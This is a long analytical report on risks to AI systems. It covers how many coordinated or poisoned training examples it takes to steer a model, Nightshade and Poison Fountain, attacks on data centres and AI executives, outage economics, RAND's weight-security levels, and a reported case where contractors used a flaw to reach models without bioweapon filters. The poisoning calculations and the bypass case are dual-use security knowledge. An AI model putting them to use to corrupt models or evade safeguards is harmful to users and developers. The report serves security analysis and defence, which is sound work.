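Here α is the group's share of the data and ξ is the share of ordinary data that already contains the signal. The gap Δ is the probability of the strongest competing answer minus that of the target answer when the signal appears in ordinary data. In the worst case Δ is 1, because ordinary examples with the signal always point to the same competing answer.

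Suppose a model trains on a million examples and the signal appears in 0.1% of the ordinary ones. A group with 1% of the data contributes 10,000 examples, against 990 ordinary examples with the signal. The model picks the more common answer for each version of the input. At worst, the 990 examples override the group's answer on 9.9% of its inputs, which leaves a guaranteed success rate of 90.1%. A group with 0.1% of the data contributes 1,000 examples against 999, so the success rate the theorem guarantees is close to zero.

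| Group's share of the data | Guarantee if 0.1% of ordinary data has the signal | Guarantee if 0.01% has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.5% | 80.1% | 98.0% |
| 0.2% | 50.1% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 90.0% |

These are minimum rates, so a group may do better. Choosing a rarer signal helps as much as recruiting, because a signal one-tenth as common lets a group one-tenth the size get almost the same guarantee. The formula also helps explain why Poison Fountain faces a harder task than someone planting a backdoor. If a group wants to change answers to ordinary inputs, its "signal" is present in all the data, so ξ is 1, and in the worst case the theorem guarantees nothing until the group supplies more than half of the data.

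Real models fall short of the best possible learner, which weakens the guarantee. The original theorem subtracted ε / (1 − ε) to account for this, where ε measures the shortfall. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) explains that this part of the proof contained an error, which Hardt and colleagues corrected by measuring the shortfall separately for each input. If the model misjudges the likelihood of the answers by up to 5 percentage points, the 90.1% guarantee falls to about 88%.

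*Statistical Collusion* adds that a group planning its strategy from its own members' data needs a minimum number of members, whatever its share. This helps reconcile the theorem with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. A trigger that never occurs in ordinary text has a ξ of zero, so no ordinary text competes with the poisoned examples, and the attacker needs only enough of them for the model to learn the pattern.

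### Résumés, playlists and Wikipedia

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict which of ten technical skills each person had. The group added a rare formatting mark to some résumés and changed their skill labels to the one it wanted the model to predict. Altering fewer than 125 résumés, or less than 0.5% of the training data, was enough to consistently control the model's output.

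Workers can usually edit their résumés but not the labels a platform uses for training. When the group changed only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of all the data. The model then listed the skill for other résumés with the mark but did not reliably rank it first. The text-only result is probably closer to what real freelancers could achieve.

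Recruitment is another obstacle, because outsiders may benefit without joining. Suppose a worker who joins gives up a tenth of what full success is worth, and outsiders get half the benefit. By Hardt and colleagues' reasoning, joining is then worthwhile only if the group succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the group's signal appears in 0.1% of ordinary data, a group with about 0.125% of the data is guaranteed a 20% success rate. A union might have to pay the first members until the group reaches that size.

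Privacy protection can also weaken a group's influence on a model. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) found this in experiments with differential privacy, which limits how far any one person's data can change a model and adds random noise. The same limits should hinder a hostile state that poisons data, so a developer can't easily block one without hindering the other. Rival groups can also interfere with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found that some strategies had unintended effects when two groups acted on the same system.

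Collective action can influence a system without making it worse for everyone else. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of how listeners could promote chosen songs by coordinating their playlists. Other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. The participants needed little technical skill, and their playlists were real ones they could listen to.

Newer evidence comes from large language models. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined 125 Wikipedia edits about animal welfare by a small group of volunteers. Three methods showed that the edits influenced models' behaviour on that subject but not on unrelated ones. One method traced answers back to training texts, another estimated how a model would have differed without the edits, and the third compared models fine-tuned with and without them.

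A measurable influence can still be too small for users to notice. But the volunteers made only 125 edits, while the Pravda network published millions of articles, which suggests that where a text appears matters as well as how much of it there is. The volunteers also may not have poisoned anything. If their edits were accurate and followed Wikipedia's rules, they improved an encyclopaedia that models also learn from.

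### Self-defence, protest or sabotage

An artist who alters only her own pictures has the strongest claim to self-defence. A developer that respects her notice against training never trains on them, and one that buys a licence can get clean originals. She also has few other options, because lawsuits are slow and notices are easy to ignore.

But self-defence normally means doing no more harm than necessary, and Nightshade affects more than the company that took the picture. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that it changes a model's behaviour for all users, including a teacher making a worksheet or a charity that can't afford an illustrator. It may not even protect the artist, since a model can still learn from her picture. Glaze is easier to defend as proportionate because it targets only people who copy a particular artist's style.

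Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial". In their view, workers and platforms want different things, and workers are entitled to pursue their own interests through the data they share. This is persuasive when an algorithm ranks people unfairly or hides how it works. It is less persuasive when an unqualified freelancer uses the agreed mark to appear as a database administrator, because this harms the employer and qualified applicants. The theorem applies equally to both cases, so it can't be used to decide which is fair.

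Poison Fountain is the hardest to justify because its purpose is to harm the model. A supporter on the forum argued that making AI worse for a while would give people time to take real action against it. Some harm to users might be justified if AI is an immediate danger to humanity, but users didn't agree to it, and someone who asks a damaged chatbot about a medicine could be hurt long before the company that built it loses money. TechRadar makes a similar objection. The damage could also fall mainly on smaller developers with weaker filters rather than on the campaign's main targets.

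If one of these attacks works, the model is compromised whether or not the attacker had a good reason. This is a judgement about security, and a reader can accept it and still think that the artist acted fairly and the developer committed theft. Corrupting data is also far less dangerous than violence against the people or buildings behind AI. Futurism introduces Poison Fountain as an option for people who think blowing up data centres goes too far.

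### The legal position

The law may offer artists some help against developers who strip protection from their pictures. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), a reply to one method of removing that protection, refers in a footnote to American rules on removing or altering "copyright management information". That term normally covers details such as the author's name and the terms of use. An invisible change designed to confuse a model conveys neither, so a court might not accept that the rules cover it.

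Liability for poisoning data would probably depend heavily on intent. An artist who publishes an altered version of her own picture hasn't broken into anyone's system, and the developer chose to collect it. She could strengthen her position by stating that the picture is protected and not for training. Someone who plants false text to damage AI models would find it harder to claim the damage was accidental. Workers who coordinate their data may break a platform's terms of service and could lose their accounts, even if no law forbids it.

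### Consent, payment and a say in decisions

Shan and colleagues hope that tools like theirs will push developers towards licensed training data. Licensing would also improve security, because a developer that knows who supplied its data has a better chance of keeping out poison from a hostile state. Poison could still get in through a dishonest or careless supplier.

Payment may disappoint individual artists. If a developer paid $100 million for 600 million pictures, artists would get about 17 cents per picture, which would hardly compensate an illustrator who loses commissions to the finished model. Artists could probably get more by bargaining together. *Sync or Sink* (2025) cites a proposal for data co-operatives, whose members would jointly control access to their information. ACA Workshop's *Oral presentations*, the programme of a workshop on collective action, includes a paper in favour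 of sharing AI revenue fairly and another on the obstacles grassroots groups face in AI policy.

An opt-out costs developers less but is useful only if somebody can enforce it. An independent auditor could search a developer's training data for works whose owners had refused, and a regulator could fine the developer for each one found. People could also withhold their data in a "data strike", which spreads no falsehoods. But withholding 1% of a model's data hardly affects it, whereas coordinated poisoning of 1% can change its answers.

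Gig workers may care less about being paid for their data than about how a platform ranks them. A platform could explain its rankings, let workers appeal to a person, and consult them before it changes the algorithm. These steps would remove some of the reasons for manipulating the data. They would not win over people who want companies to stop building powerful AI, because consulting those people doesn't give them what they want if they can't stop the work.

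## Physical attacks and lost service: from the Berlin power cut to data centres

While some artists and activists poison training data, other people attack the cables, buildings and individuals that AI depends on. On 3 January 2026, arsonists destroyed cables connected to the Lichterfelde power station in south-west Berlin, cutting off electricity to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses. About 10,000 of the households had power again within a day, but most of the others waited until 7 January, according to Computer Weekly's *Berlin anarchists cite AI in attack on key energy infrastructure* (2026). The blackout was reportedly the city's longest since the Second World War.

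The Volcano Group, a far-left network that has claimed acts of sabotage since 2011, said it had set the fire. It said it was targeting the fossil fuel economy and "energy-guzzling" digital technologies, including AI, and complained that ordinary people have no say in energy policy or in how the city develops. No AI system was the direct target, and there is no report that any AI service stopped working, but the fire left residents without electricity in January. The group apologised to the poorer residents, saying it had chosen the area for its villas and embassies. On 8 January it added that it would have waited for warmer weather if it had foreseen the consequences.

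AI probably gave existing militants one more reason to act. In 2011 the group sabotaged a Berlin railway, saying that trains carried nuclear technology and helped the state project military force. Its 2024 attack on the power supply of Tesla's factory near Berlin halted production and forced 12,000 workers to evacuate (Veilleux-Lepage 2026, *Beyond Misuse*). German police have never arrested anyone for the group's attacks. Federal prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation into the Lichterfelde fire within three days.

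Berlin's energy senator, Franziska Giffey, said the arsonists had probably found the site using public data, and that policymakers should put security before transparency. The group replied that the cables were "not publicly documented". If that is true, hiding maps would not have prevented the fire. A second route for the electricity would have protected residents better, however the arsonists found the site.

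### Shots in Indianapolis and a fire in San Francisco

Three months later, two attacks in the United States targeted people. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. A note left at the door read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in his district. Gibson supported the project, but many residents opposed it. Police called the shooting a targeted attack but had reported no arrest by late October, according to the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026).

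The note is strong evidence of the motive, but it doesn't identify the attacker. Abrams (2026) writes in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* that only one of Gibson's constituents turned to violence. But without a suspect, nobody can say whether the attacker lived in the district or objected to AI, since people also oppose data centres because of noise, water use and electricity prices.

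Prosecutors allege that on 10 April Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They say he then went to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Investigators reported finding kerosene and a list of names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He has pleaded not guilty to federal explosives charges and to state charges that include two counts of attempted murder. Nobody died in either attack.

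The cases reported since then are weaker evidence of violence against AI. Two days after the fire, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun near Altman's home, an offence that implies no political aim. In June the FBI said it had stopped a plot to attack a martial arts event at the White House with explosive drones. Abrams notes that, according to one court document, a suspect had been in contact with a group that objected to data centres' use of water. The connection to AI is distant, since the target had nothing to do with AI and water was only one of the group's complaints.

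Damage to property is more common. By early September 2026, vandals had destroyed more than 240 AI number-plate cameras made by Flock Safety. The Soufan Center (2026), a research group that studies political violence, describes sabotage of driverless cabs and a milder protest called "coning", in which activists place a traffic cone on a cab's bonnet to disrupt its sensors and make it stop.

### Counting terrorist attacks

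The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has studied whether these events form a wider pattern. Its paper, *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), examines the record of anti-AI violence and how earlier causes turned violent. Exame reports that CSIS defines terrorism as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and want to advance a political goal by frightening or coercing a wider public. CSIS counts two attacks under this definition, in Indianapolis and San Francisco. It found no connection between the attackers, no organisation directing them and no series of independent attackers inspiring one another.

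The count depends heavily on requiring an intention to kill. The Berlin arson would probably not qualify, even though the city's mayor called it terrorism and federal prosecutors are treating it that way. The destroyed cameras would not qualify either. Including political sabotage would make the count much larger, but it would put a broken camera in the same category as an attempted murder. The two American cases are included on the basis of an intention that no court has yet established.

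Abrams says violence against technology is accelerating. Two attacks can't establish a trend, although their timing is suggestive. If two unrelated attacks fell at random within a year, they would come four days or less apart only about 2% of the time. But people noticed the coincidence after it happened, and many others would have seemed just as striking. The second attacker may have copied the first, or both may have reacted to the same news. CSIS says it would revise its assessment if it saw attackers copying one another's methods, signs of coordination, or open support for violence among organised groups.

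The study also draws on two historical cases with different outcomes. Members of the African National Congress took up sabotage in 1961, after police killed protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned their organisation. Most opponents of nuclear power during the Cold War stayed peaceful. Opponents of AI today can still vote, protest and sue, which puts them closer to the second group. But the study identifies attempts by extremists to take over the cause, such as white supremacists in Michigan and Texas who put antisemitic messages on banners against data centres.

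### Harm without an obvious culprit

Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, tries to explain why AI in particular might lead to violence. He sorts the complaints into three areas. The first is economic, and includes lost jobs, wealth concentrated in a few companies, and the water and electricity that data centres take from nearby towns. The second is about power, and includes surveillance, military targeting, weak regulation and the fear that nobody will stop a technology that could end humanity. The third is personal, and includes isolation, the loss of a professional identity, and harm to particular people, such as a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a companion chatbot.

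Veilleux-Lepage argues that an "accountability gap" connects all three. Suppose an algorithm wrongly refuses a woman's benefits claim. An official bought the system, a company built it, and an engineer set its threshold months before she applied. None of them decided her case, so she has nobody to blame directly and may direct her anger at a visible target, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a building. He also describes a "tempo problem", in which AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and retraining schemes can respond to the harm.

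The theory fits the April attacks only partly. Altman makes important decisions about OpenAI, and Gibson publicly backed the data centre, so both men were accountable in a fairly ordinary way. Veilleux-Lepage could reply that visible people attract blame because the rest of the system is hidden, but that would make the theory hard to test, since attacks on responsible people and on bystanders would both support it. A better test would compare places that use similar systems but differ in whether they give people a named official and a quick appeal. If he is right, threats should be rarer in the places that do.

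An obvious objection is that hundreds of millions of people have the worries he describes, yet fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He answers that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient, and that personal circumstances and radical communities explain who turns violent. That is reasonable, but it means the framework can't be used to predict how many attacks to expect, and he doesn't claim that it can.

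Most usefully, he argues that people turn to violence most readily when they believe they have no legal way to object. Opponents of data centres do have some legal options. He cites a count by Data Center Watch of $98 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in four months of 2025, and Abrams reports that 14 states are considering moratoriums. A resident who wants to stop a data centre is therefore much more likely to succeed at a planning meeting than with a gun. But someone who wants the whole world to stop building advanced AI has no comparable forum, and may see the same evidence as proof that lawful protest only moves data centres elsewhere.

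### Monitoring the opposition

American police and intelligence agencies have started to look for signs of further attacks. Leaked documents, first reported by WIRED, use the term "anti-tech extremism". One New York bureau warned that within five years AI could lead to large protests that "devolve into civil unrest", and an intelligence-sharing centre in Pennsylvania listed extremists among several groups that might attack data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* says the documents seem to group together different ideologies, ordinary worries and online jokes. In one dispute over a data centre, police arrested a person after they spoke a few seconds past the time limit at a public hearing.

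The police have good reasons to pay attention. According to the Miami Herald, Clara Broekaert of the Soufan Center says threats against infrastructure and the people involved in it have risen sharply since early 2024 and increasingly name the officials who approve projects. Most councillors have no bodyguards, and anyone can find out where they live. The police would be failing at their job if they ignored a threat against a councillor because the person who made it also had a legitimate complaint.

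Watching everyone who opposes AI would be a poor way to find the few who are dangerous. Tom's Hardware reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre near their home, which would be about 190 million adults. If 100 of them were planning violence, a police test that caught 99% of the plotters and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about 1.9 million innocent people. About one in 19,000 of those flagged would be dangerous, and real tests are far less accurate.

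Moreno-Gama, the accused, had allegedly written online that the AI race would probably lead to human extinction, but plenty of law-abiding people think so too, including some who build these systems. The list of home addresses was a far better warning sign than this belief. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* recommends looking for this kind of evidence, such as a specific target, reconnaissance and the means to carry out an attack. This would leave most opponents alone, though it would miss an attacker who kept quiet until the last moment.

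Heavy-handed monitoring may also create the kind of threat it is meant to detect. Someone who learns that the police keep a file on her because she spoke at a planning meeting has a new reason to think lawful protest is useless. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, told WIRED that reports of "suspicious activity" often describe vague or innocent behaviour and let officers see what they want to see. Neighbours who hear about such files may stop attending meetings. Officials would then have less warning of how angry people are, and the most extreme opponents would have more influence over the rest.

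Veilleux-Lepage finds support for this worry in Rucht's comparison of anti-nuclear movements. Governments that talked to opponents early and made concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them faced more radical movements. In 1977, French police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 at the site of a planned reactor, and some previously peaceful activists later turned to sabotage. The comparison doesn't prove that repression caused the radicalism, because governments may find it easier to negotiate with movements that are already moderate. But repression did not end those movements, so the burden of proof should fall on those who favour more repression.

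Researchers who take the threat seriously mostly share this view. Mauro Lubrano, whose work on anti-technology extremism Veilleux-Lepage builds on, warns against treating legitimate concerns as security problems (Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*). An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that blurring lawful criticism with extremism damages both policy and democratic debate. CSIS wants the authorities to protect vulnerable people and buildings, keep political channels open, and avoid treating peaceful opposition as a sign of radicalisation.

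AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* reports that the FBI has promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively and that major AI companies are hiring experts in national security and counter-terrorism. Prosecuting violence is uncontroversial, but it doesn't address the complaint about surveillance of people who haven't been violent. A company whose chief executive's house has been attacked needs people who can assess threats, so hiring these experts isn't evidence that it spies on its critics. Companies could reassure critics by disclosing what kinds of information their security staff collect and when they pass it to the police.

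### Blaming foreign governments

A second way to discredit opponents is to suggest that they work for a rival state. In 2026 OpenAI described a group of accounts from China that had spread messages against data centres on social media. Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, found Russian, Chinese and Iranian state actors "amplifying the homegrown data center revolt", according to ScheerPost's *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms* (2026). Both reports are plausible, since foreign governments have an interest in slowing American AI.

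These findings don't show that foreigners created the opposition. Experts interviewed for WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* doubted claims that China funds the protests, and thought any interference was probably adding to existing disputes. Gizmodo points out that OpenAI's report helps Republicans who blame foreign actors for the backlash, and developers who want to build. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people read such findings. That is a reason to publish how many people the fake accounts reached as well as the fact that they existed, since a hundred accounts that nobody follows matter much less than one with a million readers.

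A state can amplify a real grievance cheaply and easily deny doing so. It can also benefit when its accounts are exposed if officials then treat honest opponents as foreign agents, because that increases distrust even after the accounts are gone. The targeted government can reduce this risk by removing the accounts, saying how many people they reached, and continuing to answer the complaint about the water supply.

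### Drones in the Gulf

The most destructive attacks on data centres have come from states at war. On 1 March 2026, during Iran's retaliation for American and Israeli attacks, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Another drone struck near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS confirmed this at the time in a statement quoted in *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

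At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at the data centres or hit them by accident. About a month later, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets and threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion AI data centre. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026) describes the March strikes as deliberate and reports that Iran did not carry out its threat against Stargate UAE. The list of targets makes it more believable that the 1 March strikes were deliberate, but doesn't prove it. In October, Iran's security chief said data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed.

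Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of buildings, called "availability zones", so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This works well against a fire or a broken transformer. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the entire region went offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It said that damage to several zones at once had overwhelmed its backup design (Reuters, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, The Times of Israel).

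This design works less well in war because war makes several zones likely to fail together. If each of three zones has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a year, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. If the zones instead never fail in peacetime, but there is a 1% chance of a war in which each has a 50% chance of destruction, the chance of losing at least two is 0.5%. That is about 17 times higher, even though each zone is only half as likely to fail as before. A second zone in the same country therefore gives customers good protection against accidents but much less against missiles.

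An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the outages affected some banking operations. There is no public count of how many banks lost service, or for how long. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) explains that most customers had moved elsewhere before the losses became permanent, because AWS began urging them to do so in March. Customers who kept their only copy in the damaged facilities were the worst off. Some may have had little choice, since a bank legally required to keep its records inside the country can't simply copy them abroad.

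These were ordinary cloud data centres, and the reports don't say which AI services failed with them. But organisations in the region that run AI systems on AWS depend on the same buildings. Sites built for AI put far more equipment in one place. Help Net Security cites an estimate that a single Amazon and Anthropic site in Indiana has the computing power of about 471,000 high-end processors. Destroying such a site would delay the training of the next model and leave less capacity for everyone using the current one, though it would not delete a model that also runs elsewhere.

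### Ukraine's attack on Yandex

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company behind the chatbot Alice. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. People across Russia had trouble sending e-mail, making payments and finding their way around cities. A few days later, Ukraine hit an unfinished data centre belonging to Russia's largest bank.

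The strikes probably set back Russian AI as well. The damaged sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American chips that Russia can't easily replace. But the immediate effect on the public was the loss of everyday services. The civilians who couldn't pay for their shopping had no more say in the war than the Berlin residents had in the energy policy Volcano Group opposed. President Zelensky suggested that the attack had also reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this.

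Data centres are vulnerable to this kind of warfare because they are large, they can't move, and a cheap drone can damage equipment worth billions. Governments can bury them, spread them out or surround them with air defences, but each option adds to the cost. Reuters reports that the UAE is considering the first two for its Stargate project. Spreading computers over many smaller sites would limit the damage from any one strike but make very large models harder to train, because the processors have to exchange data constantly.

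Crowds can do similar damage without drones. In 2025, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across Nepal (The Soufan Center, 2025). They were angry about corruption and unemployment, and the building wasn't an AI data centre. The disruption was nationwide because so much of the country's internet traffic depended on that one building.

### What accidents reveal about dependence

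Attacks on major AI services have so far been too few to show how much people would lose in a long outage. Accidental outages are better evidence because they stop the same services, and the operators have published fairly detailed explanations of what went wrong.

| Failure | Cause | Duration | Who lost service |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update to security software | Withdrawn after 78 minutes, but repairs took days | About 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals |
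| OpenAI, December 2024 | New monitoring tool overloaded the control systems | More than 4 hours | ChatGPT users and businesses that build on OpenAI's models |
| AWS, October 2025 | Error in the system that manages internal addresses | About 15 hours | Banks, Britain's tax authority, messaging apps and AI services |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file in the system that detects bots | Nearly 6 hours, with the worst in the first 3 | ChatGPT, the social network X and many other sites |
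| AWS in the Gulf, 2026 | Drone strikes | Months, with some data lost permanently | Some banking operations and other customers |

Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike failure affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was so large because airlines, hospitals and banks had bought the same security software. Counting users would have badly understated the risk, and the same is probably true of AI. An outage affecting a few thousand emergency dispatchers would be more serious than one affecting a million people who ask a chatbot for recipes and can wait until the next day.

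During the Cloudflare outage, ChatGPT's own computers were working, but many users couldn't reach them because their requests passed through Cloudflare first. An organisation that pays for two chatbots as a precaution may therefore lose both at once if, perhaps without its knowledge, both use the same network company or cloud. Cloudflare's engineers at first wrongly suspected an attack. In a real attack, they might make the opposite mistake and waste hours looking for a software error.

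None of this measures how badly work suffers when an AI service disappears, but there is some evidence from Italy, where ChatGPT became unavailable in spring 2023 after the data protection authority intervened. The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. That suggests people adapted quickly, though some did so by getting around the block. The result is also dated, because programmers in 2023 used ChatGPT for help with code they were writing themselves. Many now hand whole tasks to agents, and it may be harder to take over work that an agent has left half finished.

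An employer could get more recent evidence from its own records by comparing the hours of an AI outage with the same hours in other weeks. If staff answer 30% fewer letters during the outage but catch up by Friday, the service is a convenience, but the organisation depends on it if patients wait longer or nobody can explain how to process a claim without the model, whatever the terms of its contract. Short accidental outages would still understate the effect of an attack, because people can postpone work for an afternoon but not for a month, and an attacker can choose the day when an outage would do the most harm.

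### Does the market take care of availability?

The accidents partly support Banerjee and Aarne's view that market pressure keeps services available. OpenAI, AWS and Cloudflare all restored their services within a day and explained what had happened. Unhappy customers gave them enough reason to do this without a regulator's intervention. After the strikes in the Gulf, the cost of insuring buildings there rose, which gives companies a reason to build somewhere safer.

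But the supplier loses only a small part of what its customers lose. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after the CrowdStrike update and put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers said its contract limited its liability to a few million dollars, about 1% of that amount, and Delta sued. CrowdStrike kept about 97% of its subscription revenue from existing customers, partly because replacing security software across a large company is slow and expensive.

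Cloud contracts work in a similar way. If a machine rented from AWS were unavailable for 15 hours in a month, Amazon's standard terms would let the customer claim a credit of 30% of that month's fee. A tax office that paid $10,000 a month would get $3,000 in credit, even if the outage had stopped it from collecting millions, and the taxpayers who couldn't file would get nothing. The terms also exclude events beyond Amazon's reasonable control, so a customer would be unlikely to get credit for an outage caused by a drone strike.

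Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance each year of an outage that would cost it $200 million and its customers another $5 billion. It could remove the risk by spending $20 million a year. This would save the supplier only $2 million a year on average, so it has no commercial reason to spend the money. If customers' losses are included, the average saving is $52 million a year, which justifies the spending. Customers could in theory pay the supplier to remove the risk, but each would prefer the others to pay, and few can tell from outside whether one supplier is safer than another.

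The market handles short, frequent failures reasonably well, because customers notice them and can compare suppliers. It handles rare failures that hit everyone at once much worse, and these are what a hostile state would try to cause. A large bank or ministry can negotiate higher compensation or ask to inspect the supplier's backup arrangements, but a village clinic that uses the same service has to accept the standard contract.

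## How organisations can prepare

Suppliers' contracts rarely cover customers' losses from an outage, so organisations that rely on AI have to prepare for failures themselves. But preparation has to begin with the companies that build the models, because customers can't stop a spy from copying a developer's weights or remove poisoned data from its training set.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) grades a developer's security in levels, according to the strongest attacker it would probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies, and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. They listed security measures for each level, and each level builds on the one below.

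| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, well-funded terrorist groups and insiders | Strict limits on who can reach the weights, two independent layers of security |
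| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Critical protections built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stored on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

SL4 is meant to withstand operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, and SL5 to withstand the few it considers most important. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's most important operations.

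When RAND (2024) announced the study, it gave the example of finding and exploiting a flaw in a developer's machine-learning software. In one operation against a company with only basic security, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of success, and the most capable state more than 80%. If five amateurs each had an independent 15% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 56%.

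RAND's scale covers only the theft of weights, not poisoned training data, tampering or outages, so a developer at SL5 could still train its next model on poisoned web pages. Some of the measures would also help against tampering, but Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable scale for integrity.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not confirm this, and neither company immediately answered its questions, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied the companies' practices, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3. Whether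 they meet SL3 is important because it is the first level designed to stop insiders.

Anthropic said it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the task needed continued cooperation between companies and governments. But in its August risk report, it had already conceded that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers. It also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so this admission is better evidence than the anonymous sources. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, similarly estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

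Reaching SL3 no longer requires much invention. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack and is meant to be feasible within six to 12 months. In 2024 RAND called SL5 impossible with the technology of the time, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could build SL5 sites from proven technology, including links that carry data in only one direction. These sites would only run finished models, with fixed software, few outside connections and strict limits on who may enter. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A chatbot that searches the web for hundreds of millions of people could hardly work under those conditions.

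### Signatures and data records

A developer can use a secret digital key to sign the checksum of a model's weights file. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check that the file came from the developer and that nobody has altered it since. This would catch tampering such as Fogel and colleagues' changes to Qwen. It would also have exposed the fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face if users had checked and OpenAI had signed the setup program as well as the weights.

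A signature check would not detect poisoned training data or changes an insider made before the model was signed. It would also miss a doctored model if the attacker had stolen the signing key, much as TeamPCP's malware stole the tokens that programmers use to publish software. Keeping the key on a separate device and requiring two people to use it makes this kind of attack harder.

Customers of a closed model can't check its file because they never receive it. Confidential computing may eventually help them. It runs the model in a sealed part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read, and the chip can issue a signed statement of what it has loaded. In 2024, RAND thought the technology promising but not ready for everyday use. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research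 what would most improve AI security, and confidential computing ranked fourth in importance.

Data records cover part of what signatures miss. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep an auditable record of each model's training data and its sources. If a developer learns that a spy agency has controlled a certain website since March, it can use the record to find which models were trained on pages collected from the site since then. Without a record, it would have to suspect all its recent models. But knowing where a document came from doesn't establish that it is safe. The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments could have come from 250 respectable websites.

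### Insiders

In April 2026 an outsider warned Anthropic about a problem with its contractors. A few people at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw to get an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Nobody took model weights or customer data. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but its own monitoring had not flagged it.

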